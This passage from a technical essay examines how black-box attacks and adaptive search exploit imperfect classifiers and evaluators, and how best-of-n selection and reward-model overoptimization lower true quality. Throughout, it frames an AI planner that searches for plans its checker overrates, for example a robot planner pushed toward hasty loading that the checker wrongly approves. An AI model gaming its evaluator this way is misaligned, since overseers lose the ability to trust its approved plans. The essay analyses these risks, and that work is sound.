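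Chen and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network from Madry and colleagues, apparently the same one that had largely withstood Square Attack. With 50,000 labels per digit, HopSkipJump reduced its accuracy to 87.58%, compared with 88.25% for Square Attack. The difference is within the sampling error of a test on 1,000 digits, so the two attacks seem to have found roughly the same errors.

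### What each kind of feedback costs

Ilyas and colleagues measured the effect of withholding scores, using the same classifier, the same budget of 0.05 and randomly chosen targets throughout. In their middle setting, a query returns only the top label and its score. If the attack started from the tiger cat, the score for "bus" would not appear, so the attack starts from a picture of a bus. It alternates between moving the picture as far towards the cat as it can while "bus" stays the top label and using NES to raise the score for "bus" again.

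An attacker who sees only labels has to build a substitute for the score. The attacker makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and counts how many the classifier labels "bus". If it labels 31 of 50 copies "bus", the substitute score is 0.62. A picture deep inside the "bus" region keeps its label under noise more often than one near the edge, so the substitute roughly tracks the hidden score. But each substitute score takes many queries, and NES needs many scores for each gradient estimate.

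| A query returns | Pictures | Success rate | Median queries | Time at 10 ms per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | 2 minutes |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | 8 minutes |
| Top label | 100 | 90% | about 2,700,000 | 7.5 hours |

Hiding all but the top score multiplied the median number of queries by about four, and hiding that score too multiplied it by another 54. A developer in 2018 could reasonably have concluded that returning only a verdict was over 200 times safer than returning all the scores.

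Later attacks closed most of that gap, at least for untargeted attacks. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) finds the better of two directions without measuring the distance to the boundary along either. It tries both at the same strength, and if only one changes the label, that one reaches the boundary sooner. At the median strength, each direction has an even chance of changing the label, so exactly one does so half the time (if the two are independent). Ranking them therefore takes two attempts on average, or four queries, whereas a binary search needs about ten to measure one direction. In experiments on six ImageNet classifiers, the average was between 3.4 and 3.9 queries.

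With a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, the label-only attack succeeded on 99.7% of pictures on Inception v3, using an average of 418 queries and a median of 149. Square Attack, which uses the scores, had the same success rate with an average of 197 queries and a median of 24. On ResNet-50, the label-only attack averaged 686 queries and Square Attack averaged 73. The papers used different pictures and perhaps different trained copies of the networks, but these figures suggest that an attacker who sees only labels needs between two and ten times as many queries on average.

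HopSkipJump did far worse in the same tests, succeeding on 12.7% of pictures on ResNet-50, which is hard to reconcile with the median change of 0.017 after 5,000 queries in its original test. The original test used 100 pictures from ten classes, and the rerun may have used the version of the attack that minimizes the L2 norm. Success rates for rival attacks deserve some caution when they come from a paper that proposes a new attack.

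*Triangle Attack* (2021), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, drops the requirement to stay on the boundary and searches among the broad, slowly varying patterns in a picture. With 1,000 labels, it succeeded on 81.5% to 95% of pictures across five classifiers, under a budget equivalent to an L2 distance of about 19. On a commercial service from Tencent, it succeeded on 17 of 20 pictures within 500 queries. Most of its success came from the choice of patterns. On ResNet-18, it succeeded on 94% of pictures when it searched broad patterns and 17.5% when it searched the raw pixels.

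Targeted attacks still need many more queries when they see only labels. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's perturbations still exceeded the usual size limit on most ImageNet images, while Square Attack, which uses scores, needed a median of 2,859 queries.

### Rows in a table

A plan is often more like a spreadsheet row than a photograph, with a few dozen entries, some of them categories. Binary search doesn't work on categories, because there is no midpoint between "by road" and "by rail". *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the boundary method to such data. The attack changes the most influential entries first, replaces categories only with other valid categories, and then moves entries back towards their original values. The paper reports success rates above 95% on eight models, including decision trees and transformers, with an average of ten steps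 or fewer.

This is weak evidence that returning only a verdict gives little protection. The step counts are not query counts, and they don't show how many queries it took to rank the entries by influence. In several of the datasets, it is also doubtful that a changed label is a mistake. One task is to predict which way a balance tips from the weights and their distances from the pivot. Changing a weight may change which way the balance tips, making the new label correct. The study does suggest that an attacker can search mixed data using labels, but its success rates may count many correct answers as errors.

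### Which of these two is better?

A preference judge also returns a single bit, but that bit is much more useful to a search. A label compares a plan with the evaluator's fixed threshold, which may be far away. When a judge compares a new plan with the current one, the current plan is the threshold, so the planner is in effect always at the boundary, where one bit gives the sign of the slope in the direction of the change.

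HopSkipJump's formula then works from any starting plan, provided the planner can make small changes in many directions. The planner sets φ to +1 if the judge prefers the changed plan and −1 if it prefers the current one. The planner doesn't need a binary search or a plan that the judge already overrates.

Random search can use comparisons without any changes. If a judge ranked pictures by the same loss, Square Attack would keep and reject the same squares, so its average of 4,584 queries per targeted attack would become 4,584 comparisons. Best-of-n also works, since a knockout tournament finds the best of n options in n − 1 comparisons.

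This assumes that the judge always picks the option it rates higher. A noisy judge, like those that Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong study, may pick the other one when the two are close. A common formula gives the better option a probability of 1/(1 + e^−Δ) of winning, where Δ is its lead in score. With a lead of 1, the better option wins 73% of the time, and a majority vote over about 11 repeats is right 95% of the time. With a lead of 0.1, it wins 52.5% of the time, and the same reliability takes about 1,100 repeats. Because an improvement one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many comparisons to detect, a noisy judge hinders a planner much more when it refines a plan in tiny steps than when it makes large changes.

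A trained network that compares options deterministically has no such noise, so repeating a question gives no new information. It may still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case a search can cycle among them. But if its preferences are consistent, replacing its scores with comparisons gives almost no protection against random search.

### Starting without an approved plan

Returning only a verdict can protect an evaluator more than returning a comparison, because the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump must start from an input that already gets the verdict the attacker wants. Such an input is easy to find for images, where random noise or a photograph of a different object will work. A planner whose evaluator approves or rejects plans would have to start from an approved plan, which it may not have.

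The search can start from a plan that the checker was right to approve. Brendel and colleagues point out that the label of their starting picture may make sense to people, as it did for the dalmatian. The error appears during the search. Suppose a checker has rightly approved a careful loading order for the warehouse robot, which is also meant to load the van quickly. The robot's planner can shorten the procedure bit by bit, keeping every change that the checker still approves. This is HopSkipJump's problem with loading time in place of distance to the original image, and it pushes the plan to the edge of what the checker accepts. If the checker wrongly approves some hasty way of loading glassware, minimizing loading time can lead the search to it.

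A planner whose only goal is approval can stop at the first approved plan. It has no reason to look for a plan that the checker overrates even more, since every approved plan gets the same verdict.

A planner with no approved plan has to guess until it finds one. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) shows that guessing can work well. The attack starts from the original picture and stays within the budget throughout. Every query returns the same result until one succeeds, so the attacker learns only which areas to avoid. A statistical model therefore places the next guesses away from the failures. As in *ZOO*, the attacker searches coarse patterns, here at most 18 by 18 pixels, and enlarges them.

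With at most 1,000 labels and a perturbation budget of 0.05, this untargeted attack succeeded on 67% of pictures on ResNet-50 and 44% on Inception v3. Successful attacks took an average of 46 and 72 queries, respectively. So few blind guesses can be enough only if many coarse patterns cause errors. If only one proposal in a million would be approved, independent guesses would take a million queries on average to find one, and a planner that saw only verdicts couldn't tell whether its rejected proposals were getting closer to approval.

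## Why does adaptive search need so many fewer queries than sampling?

The scores a planner receives indicate whether it is getting closer to a high-scoring option. Best-of-n doesn't use them to choose its next draw, so its thousandth draw is no better on average than its first. An adaptive search uses them to decide what to try next, so it needs far fewer queries when the search space has many dimensions.

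### Ten thousand switches

Take a made-up evaluator that reads 10,000 switches, each set to +1 or −1, like pixels that an attacker may shift up or down by a fixed amount. Every switch has a hidden weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The score is

S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d, with d = 10,000

If the switches don't affect true quality, just as tiny pixel changes don't alter what a picture shows, then any rise in the score is evaluator error.

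If the planner sets the switches at random, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about √d = 100 points. The score is highest when each switch has the same sign as its weight, because every term is then positive. The average size of a weight is √(2/π), or about 0.798, so the maximum is about 7,979 points. That is √(2d/π), or about 80, standard deviations above zero. The heights below are all measured in these standard deviations.

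The best of a million random options scores about 4.9. The chance that a random option scores above 10 is about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, so finding one takes about 10²³ samples. At a billion options per second, sampling that many would take roughly four million years.

Now let the planner flip one switch at a time, query the score, and keep the flip if the score rises. About half the switches start with the wrong sign, so each query has an even chance of an improvement. Correcting a switch changes its term from −|w| to +|w|, a gain of 2 × 0.798 ≈ 1.6 points on average. The expected gain per query is half that, 0.798 points, or about 0.008 standard deviations. Reaching 10 therefore takes 10 / 0.00798 ≈ 1,250 queries. After 10,000 queries, the planner has tested every switch and reached the maximum. (As a check, 5,000 corrections at 1.596 points each add up to 7,980 points.)

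This planner works through the switches in order. A planner that picks switches at random, with repeats, needs about 1,340 queries to reach 10. After 10,000 queries it has reached about 50, because it has not yet picked 37% of the switches.

An attacker who could read the weights would set all the switches correctly at once. Hiding the weights means the attacker needs 10,000 queries, which a fast evaluator can answer in minutes.

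### What best-of-n throws away

Best-of-n is ahead of single flips for roughly the first 370 queries, because one flip changes the score by only a point or two, while the scores of fresh samples vary by 100.

Larger flips remove this disadvantage. Suppose the planner flips switches in groups of 64. Each group's contribution to the score is a random sum with a standard deviation of √64 = 8 points. There are about 156 groups, and the planner flips each one that lowers the score. Every group then contributes a positive amount, 6.4 points on average, so the planner reaches about 1,000 points after 156 queries instead of 1,250. To go much higher it has to break up the groups, so it does best by starting with large changes and moving to smaller ones. Square Attack (Andriushchenko et al.) shrinks its squares in the same way and compares this to the shrinking steps of gradient methods.

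Random samples would also be enough to reach 10 if the planner used all of their scores instead of only the highest, since every score contains a little information about the weights. The planner can multiply each random option by its score and average the results, much as NES does with its random directions. This gives an estimate of every weight. After n = 160 samples the estimates are very noisy, but if the planner sets each switch to the sign of its estimate, the expected score is

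√(2d/π) / √(1 + d/n) = 79.8 / √63.5 ≈ 10

The best of the same 160 samples would reach only about 2.7. The entire difference comes from one final option that the planner builds from the earlier scores.

### What theory guarantees

The made-up evaluator is linear, so its slopes are the same everywhere. A real evaluator's slopes change as the option changes, and a search has to keep measuring them. The best-understood case is a convex function, which is shaped like a bowl, so that a search for the lowest point can't get stuck in a false bottom. (A planner that wants a high score can minimize the score's negative.)

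Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, proved that methods using random directions and function values usually need at most n times as many iterations as standard gradient methods, where n is the number of dimensions. *Randomized gradient-free methods in convex optimization* (2022), a survey, gives the formula behind this factor. A search that measures the slope along one random direction e can estimate the gradient as

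d · ⟨∇f, e⟩ · e

where ⟨∇f, e⟩ is the slope along e. Like the NES estimate, this is right on average, but its squared length averages d times that of the true gradient. Almost all of the extra length points in useless directions, so the search has to take much shorter steps.

A program with access to a function's internals can compute its entire gradient with at most four times the work of computing the function once, as Nesterov (2011) points out in an earlier version of *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*.

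*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) showed that in general no cleverer method can avoid the factor. The paper studied functions with a random element, such as a simulator that draws different weather on each run. Getting within ε of the best value takes about 1/ε² steps with gradients and about d/ε² with pairs of scores, and no method using pairs of scores can improve on d/ε² by more than a constant or logarithmic factor. The hard cases in the proof are linear functions, like the score of the 10,000 switches.

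Both scores in a pair must come from the same random draw, for example by testing two plans in the same simulated weather. If each draw gives only one score, the worst-case number of queries rises to d²/ε². A planner that can rerun its simulator with the same random seed avoids these extra queries.

Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, gave the search every other advantage. It receives exact scores, may query any point, and can compute for as long as it likes between queries. It must succeed at least two-thirds of the time on every smooth convex function. Even so, it needs at least 5d/16 queries to close fifteen-sixteenths of the largest gap it could start with. For greater accuracy, the bound grows in proportion to

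d · min{d, √(LR²/ε)}

where L limits how quickly the slopes change, R is how far away the minimum may lie, and ε is the error allowed.

For a picture with 150,528 numbers, 5d/16 is 47,040 queries. Square Attack averaged 73 on ResNet-50.

There is no contradiction, because neural networks aren't convex and an attack doesn't have to find the optimum. But the theory for non-convex functions guarantees much less. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that random search on a smooth function, with no perturbation budget, eventually reaches a point where the slope is close to zero. The smallest expected slope over T steps is at most a constant divided by √T. Such a point may be a good local optimum, a poor one or a plateau, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the search finds an error.

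The proof also requires proposals that overlap to some extent with every possible direction, and Square Attack's proposals don't. For example, if the score's slopes alternate between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel in a checkerboard pattern, a square two pixels wide covers two of each, so changing all four pixels by the same amount doesn't change the score. The theorem does cover a version of the attack that gives each pixel in the square its own random sign, but that version is slower, averaging 153 queries on ResNet-50 instead of 73.

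### Why attacks need fewer queries than the dimension suggests

One reason is that an attacker can stop at the first error. If any score above 10 counts as an error, the planner with 10,000 switches has to raise the score only an eighth of the way to the maximum.

The other reason is that evaluators have patterns a search can exploit. The hard cases Dorn and colleagues construct are randomly shaped bowls, so a search can't guess which directions matter. Image classifiers are more predictable, since their scores tend to have similar slopes with respect to neighbouring pixels.

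Suppose the switches come in 100 blocks of 100, and all the switches in a block share one weight. A planner that knows this can give every switch in a block the same setting. The contributions within each block then add up instead of cancelling, so the scores of random options spread ten times as widely as before.

| Search | Queries to reach 10 | Queries to reach 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, each switch set independently | about 10²³ | over 10⁵⁰⁰ |
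| Flipping one switch at a time | about 1,250 | about 6,300 |
| Sampling, each block set as a unit | about 6 | millions |
| Flipping one block at a time | about 13 | about 63 |

With the right proposals, even sampling reaches 10 almost immediately, which may be why random stripes alone were enough for half the pictures on VGG-16, but reaching 50 still requires adaptive search.

To measure the effect of proposals on a real classifier, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated their ResNet-50 test with the same loop, varying only the starting pattern and the shape and signs of the proposed changes. Every version of the attack succeeded on all the images.

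| Pixels changed in each step | Signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Random for each pixel | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Random for each pixel | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random | 91 | 26 |
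| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Gathering the changed pixels into a square cut the average number of queries from 401 to 153, and using the same sign for all changes to a given colour within the square cut it to 73. The paper explains the second gain with arithmetic similar to that for the blocks. If all the slopes within a square h pixels wide are equal, a uniform change moves the score in proportion to h², while random signs move it roughly in proportion to h. For a square 50 pixels wide, these factors are 2,500 and about 50.

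The proposals didn't need careful tuning. The average number of queries stayed below 140 when the first squares covered anywhere from 1.25% to 40% of the picture.

Even the worst version needed only 401 queries, less than 0.3% of the number of dimensions. Good proposals made the search five times faster, but this classifier was easy to attack even with poor ones.

Better proposals help less when they contain no knowledge of the evaluator. *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack Based on Latin Hypercube Sampling* (Wang, Lin and Wang, 2022) spread a label-only attack's random directions more evenly than independent draws would. On ResNet-50, the mean L2 distance to the original picture after 1,000 queries was 40.7 with HopSkipJump and 33.6 with the more evenly spread directions. After 20,000 queries the distances were almost equal, at 5.1 and 5.0.

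### Gradients from another model

A surrogate can supply proposals that fit the evaluator much more closely than random directions do, even if its gradient is inaccurate. In 150,528 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the true gradient is typically about 0.003. Suppose the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient, which puts it about 84 degrees off. Matching that with random directions would take about 1,500 of them, or 3,000 queries at two per direction.

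Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, combined the two sources in an attack called P-RGF. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, the attacker first uses some queries to estimate how well the surrogate's gradient lines up with the evaluator's. The attacker then draws directions that mix the surrogate's gradient with random noise, giving the surrogate's gradient more weight when the two gradients agree more closely.

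A surrogate is useful even when its gradient points the wrong way. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced the SWITCH attack, in which the attacker steps along the surrogate's gradient and checks the score. If the score has fallen, the attacker tries the opposite direction, which should raise it because the score is roughly linear over short distances. Each step takes one or two queries. When neither direction helps, an extended version uses about 50 queries for a random gradient estimate and then returns to the surrogate.

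*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) uses a fallback that needs fewer queries. A classifier with 1,000 class scores has 1,000 gradients for any picture, one per class. A small change at right angles to all of them has almost no effect on any score. If the surrogate's gradients resemble the evaluator's, the attacker can search only combinations of the surrogate's gradients, which reduces the search on Inception v3 from 268,203 dimensions to 1,000. The attacker first tries a step along the surrogate's gradient for the attack itself, then a step in the opposite direction. If both fail, the attacker tries random combinations of the surrogate's 1,000 class gradients until one raises the score.

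They attacked 2,000 pictures per classifier with a single surrogate, ResNet-152, in the untargeted setting.

| Classifier | Median queries | Success rate | Success rate without the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.90% | 58.55% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.85% | 75.90% |
| Inception v3 | 18 | 98.60% | 38.25% |

The last column shows that the surrogate's main gradient was often enough, but on Inception v3 it failed on most pictures. The attacker used scores from the real evaluator to decide when to abandon that gradient and to find an alternative that worked. With four surrogates instead of one, the median number of queries on Inception v3 fell to 9, and the success rate without the fallback rose to 80.20%.

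In the same tests, P-RGF needed a median of 128, 62 and 282 queries on the three classifiers with its original settings, and 48, 16 and 90 with settings borrowed from a later attack. Much of the apparent progress between published attacks may therefore come from tuning. These medians can't be compared directly with Square Attack's, because the L2 budget was more than twice the one Andriushchenko and colleagues used.

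The surrogates had other advantages that a planner might lack. They were trained on the same pictures as the classifiers they imitated, and ResNet-152 is a larger version of ResNet-50. Ma and colleagues note that attacks relying entirely on a surrogate tend to do badly when the two networks have very different structures or when the attack is targeted, and a planner's situation is closest to a targeted attack. A planner trained on much the same data as its evaluator might have a good surrogate without anyone intending it. Otherwise, its guesses may be little better than random directions.

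### When feedback doesn't help

Adaptive search gains nothing if the score is flat except at isolated points. Suppose an evaluator has 20 switches and gives one of their 2²⁰ (1,048,576) settings a score of one and all the others zero. Each failed query rules out only the setting it tried, so even a search that never repeats itself needs about 524,000 queries on average. With a linear score over the same 20 switches, about 20 queries would be enough.

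A score that varies everywhere can also fail to guide a search, if nearby settings have unrelated scores. Suppose the evaluator with 10,000 switches assigned each setting an unrelated random score, with the same bell curve as before. Flipping one switch would then be like drawing a new sample, so keeping every improvement would be no better than best-of-n. It would eventually be worse, because each setting has only 10,000 others a single flip away. After some tens of thousands of queries, the planner would typically be stuck at a height of roughly 4, with no single flip that helps, while best-of-n would reach about 4.9 after a million.

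Linear scores and unrelated scores differ in how often a small change still helps once the score is high. At a height of 10, about 44% of single flips improve the linear score, because nearly half of the switches are still wrong. With unrelated scores, only about one flip in 10²³ would improve the score.

Many scores probably fall somewhere in between. A plan may improve only if two changes happen together, such as moving a heavy parcel to the floor of the van and moving the box already there. A search that makes one change at a time then gets stuck. With 10,000 possible changes there are about 50 million pairs, so trying pairs blindly is slow. A planner that proposes swaps would make both changes in one step. Whether an evaluator's scores give useful feedback therefore depends partly on which changes the planner proposes.

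Even with a strict limit on queries, how far a planner that sees only scores can raise them depends on its search method and what it knows about the evaluator. With 1,000 queries to the original 10,000-switch evaluator, best-of-n reaches about 3.2, single flips reach about 8, and averaging random options weighted by their scores reaches about 24. If the evaluator's weights come in blocks and the planner knows this, 100 queries are enough to reach 80.

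## When a planner samples options and keeps the top scorer, does true quality fall?

Best-of-n is the weakest planner that uses scores, since it uses them only to pick a winner at the end, but it can still pick an option that the evaluator overrates. If the evaluator hugely overrates one option in a thousand, a few thousand draws will almost certainly include such an option, and the planner will pick it. Whether true quality falls as n grows depends mainly on how large these rare errors are compared with real differences in quality.

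### How far selection moves the planner

Researchers usually measure the effect of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of options the planner picks and the distribution it samples from. This is the average, over the options the planner picks, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made each option.

For best-of-n it has a simple formula. Rank all possible options by score on a scale u from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, but the best of n lands at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. An option at the very top becomes n times as likely as before, and no option gains more than that. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners, and since ln u averages −1/n for a winner,

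KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

In nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, this gives 1.40 for n = 10, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 12.82 for n = 1,000,000. Once n is large, drawing ten times as many options adds only about 2.3 nats.

The formula assumes that no two options tie. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an upper bound that is tight only under certain assumptions. For example, if an evaluator approves half of all options and rejects the rest, a planner that picks at random among approved options makes each of them at most twice as likely. The divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, even after a million draws.

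### Ordinary errors and rare glitches

Suppose a planner samples 1,000 options and keeps the one with the highest score, where score = quality + error, and quality and error are independent standard normal variables. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to that score on average, so the chosen option's quality averages about 2.3.

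More generally, with independent normal errors, the share of the winner's score that comes from quality is

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show. If the errors had twice the standard deviation of quality, this share would be a fifth. The best of 1,000 would score 7.2 on average, with a quality of only 1.4. The planner would badly overestimate its plan, but drawing more options would still improve the plan.

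Suppose an evaluator scores 999 in 1,000 options exactly right, but a glitch adds thousands of points to the rest, whatever their quality. The amount added varies so widely that quality has practically no effect on which glitched option scores highest. If none of the planner's n options is glitched, it picks the one with the highest true quality. Otherwise, it picks a glitched option, whose true quality is zero on average, the same as that of a random option.

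| Options drawn | KL divergence | Winner's quality, normal errors | Winner's quality, rare glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.72 | 0.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.44 | 0.00 |

At up to 100 draws, the evaluator with glitches is the better of the two. A developer who compared them in that range would choose it, and would then get worthless plans after increasing the number of draws to 10,000.

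### Conditions on the tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove when each of these outcomes occurs. Their planner picks at random from the options that score above a threshold t, and they let t rise. Best-of-n does nearly the same thing, with t near the cutoff for the top 1/n of scores.

Let V be quality and X the error. In the first theorem, the two are independent, V has a finite mean, and X is subexponential. This means that for large x, the chance that two independent errors add up to more than x is about twice the chance that one error alone exceeds x. In other words, a huge total almost always comes from one huge error. The error's tail must also be thick enough compared with that of quality that

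tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1

Under these conditions, the average quality of the selected options falls back to the average over all options. This is because a very high score almost always comes from one enormous error, and an option of any quality can have one.

Under the second theorem, selected quality rises without limit if V and X are independent, V has no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0. Normally distributed errors meet the last condition.

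Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study it for specific pairs of distributions, including some in between. They keep the top fraction α of options by score and ask whether a higher score still goes with higher quality among those options. They call the law weak if this correlation falls to zero and strong if it turns negative.

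| Quality | Error | As selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation falls to zero, but extremely slowly |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Quality rises, then stays level |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Quality rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation turns negative |

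The negative correlation arises because, under a power law, an error that has to clear a higher threshold tends to overshoot it by more. A bad option needs a larger error than a good one to reach the top group, so the bad options that get there tend to score higher. Even so, in the third row selection only erases the earlier gains, and the planner does no worse than if it had picked at random.

For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(ρ⁻² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality over all options. With a correlation of 0.99, this is the top 14%, or roughly best-of-7. By this rule, safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the example with normal errors, the correlation is only 0.71, yet selection keeps helping however many options the planner draws. A high correlation on ordinary options is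 therefore weak evidence that a planner can safely keep only the very highest scorers.

### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022, with language models that are now several generations old. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of them to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers for a proxy's score and graded the results with the gold model.

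They compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the unoptimized model's gold score set to zero, the fitted curves were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

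The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at βd when d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

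The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, so the gold score changes slowly as n increases. If the gold score peaked at n = 100, it would not fall back to its starting level until about five million draws.

The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and also held when tested up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The language models that produced the answers, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

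KL divergence was a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because reinforcement learning used far more of it for the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

The reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score and found that the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

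The gold model is also a trained network, with the same architecture as the proxies. Any error it shares with a proxy counts as quality in this experiment, so true quality could start to fall earlier than the curves show.

### Why the gold score fell

Independent normal errors can't explain the peak, because with such errors quality always rises. Heavy-tailed errors could, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models. Scores from one of these, Starling 7B-alpha, looked approximately normal for 16,000 short texts written by a language model, but were more ambiguous for 30,000 strings of random tokens.

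A targeted search for high-scoring strings also found no evidence of a heavy tail. The best string it found raised the score only modestly and was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats. However, a sample of 16,000 is likely to miss an error that occurs once in a million answers, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

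Kwa and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. They give an example in which quality is standard normal and the evaluator is exact for options with quality above 1 or below −1. For options in between, it adds a normal error with a variance of 4. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and no error has a heavy tail. But a score of 6 almost never comes from an option with a quality of 6. It comes from a middling option with a large error, so the winner's quality can't keep rising. (The paper gives its limit as zero. It should be 1, because the highest scores favour the best of the middling options, but either way further selection achieves little.)

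Selection can also lower true quality when the evaluator's error depends on that quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality, but a thicker tail for worse options. As the planner selects harder, the top scorer's expected true quality falls without limit.

They also simulated something close to best-of-100,000. The options were recommendation algorithms that differed in how strongly they reacted to a user's feedback. The evaluator was a simulator that underestimated how much past recommendations shape what the user asks for. Predicted and true satisfaction correlated at 0.8, but the algorithm with the highest prediction, 61,099, had a true value of 986. The highest true value in the sample was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present this toy example as strong evidence about real systems.

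Reinforcement learning often penalizes KL divergence from the original model as a safeguard. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early did. Kwa and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence gives no protection when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, so one option in a billion has an error above 1,000. A model that produces such options 1% of the time gains at least 10 points in average score, at a divergence of about 0.15, which is less than the 0.19 of best-of-2. Best-of-n would need about a billion draws to find one of these options, so the theorem is a greater concern for training and adaptive search.

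### How good can best-of-n be?

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how well any method can do with an imperfect evaluator. The planner can sample answers from a base model and see each answer's score and probability. The planner's loss is how far the expected true quality of its answer falls below that of a better planner's answers. This better planner is called the comparator.

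The result depends on two quantities. The first, ε², is the evaluator's mean squared error on the base model's ordinary answers. The second is coverage, C, which measures how much likelier the comparator makes its own answers than the base model does. If the comparator picks evenly from the base model's best 1% of answers, C is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, every method loses at least

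¼ · √(C · ε²)

For best-of-n, leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove an upper bound on the loss of

C/n + √(n · ε²)

The first term falls as n grows, because the planner becomes more likely to draw a good answer. The second rises, because selection can make an answer up to n times as likely, which can multiply the mean squared error by up to n. With the best choice of n, the bound shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's loss shrinks in proportion to ε. Ignoring C and the constants, an ε of 0.001 gives a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.001. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which no choice of n avoids the slower rate.

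Best-of-n matches the best possible rate if no answer is more than a fixed number of times as likely under the comparator as under the base model. This assumption is stricter than average coverage, which allows a few answers to exceed any such limit.

The paper's method makes an answer's chance of selection proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, so an answer with an extreme score can't exclude all the other good answers. A separate setting controls how cautious the planner is, so the guarantee still holds as n, the number of sampled answers, grows. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell with best-of-n but didn't fall with the new method.

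### The same method under another measure

Sriraman and Block (2026; Block also co-wrote the 2025 paper) judge best-of-n more favourably in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* by measuring quality and error differently. They measure quality by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is truly better than a random answer from the base model. They measure the evaluator's error by δ, the share of random pairs of answers that it puts in the wrong order. A pair tied in either the evaluator's scores or true quality, but not both, counts as half an error.

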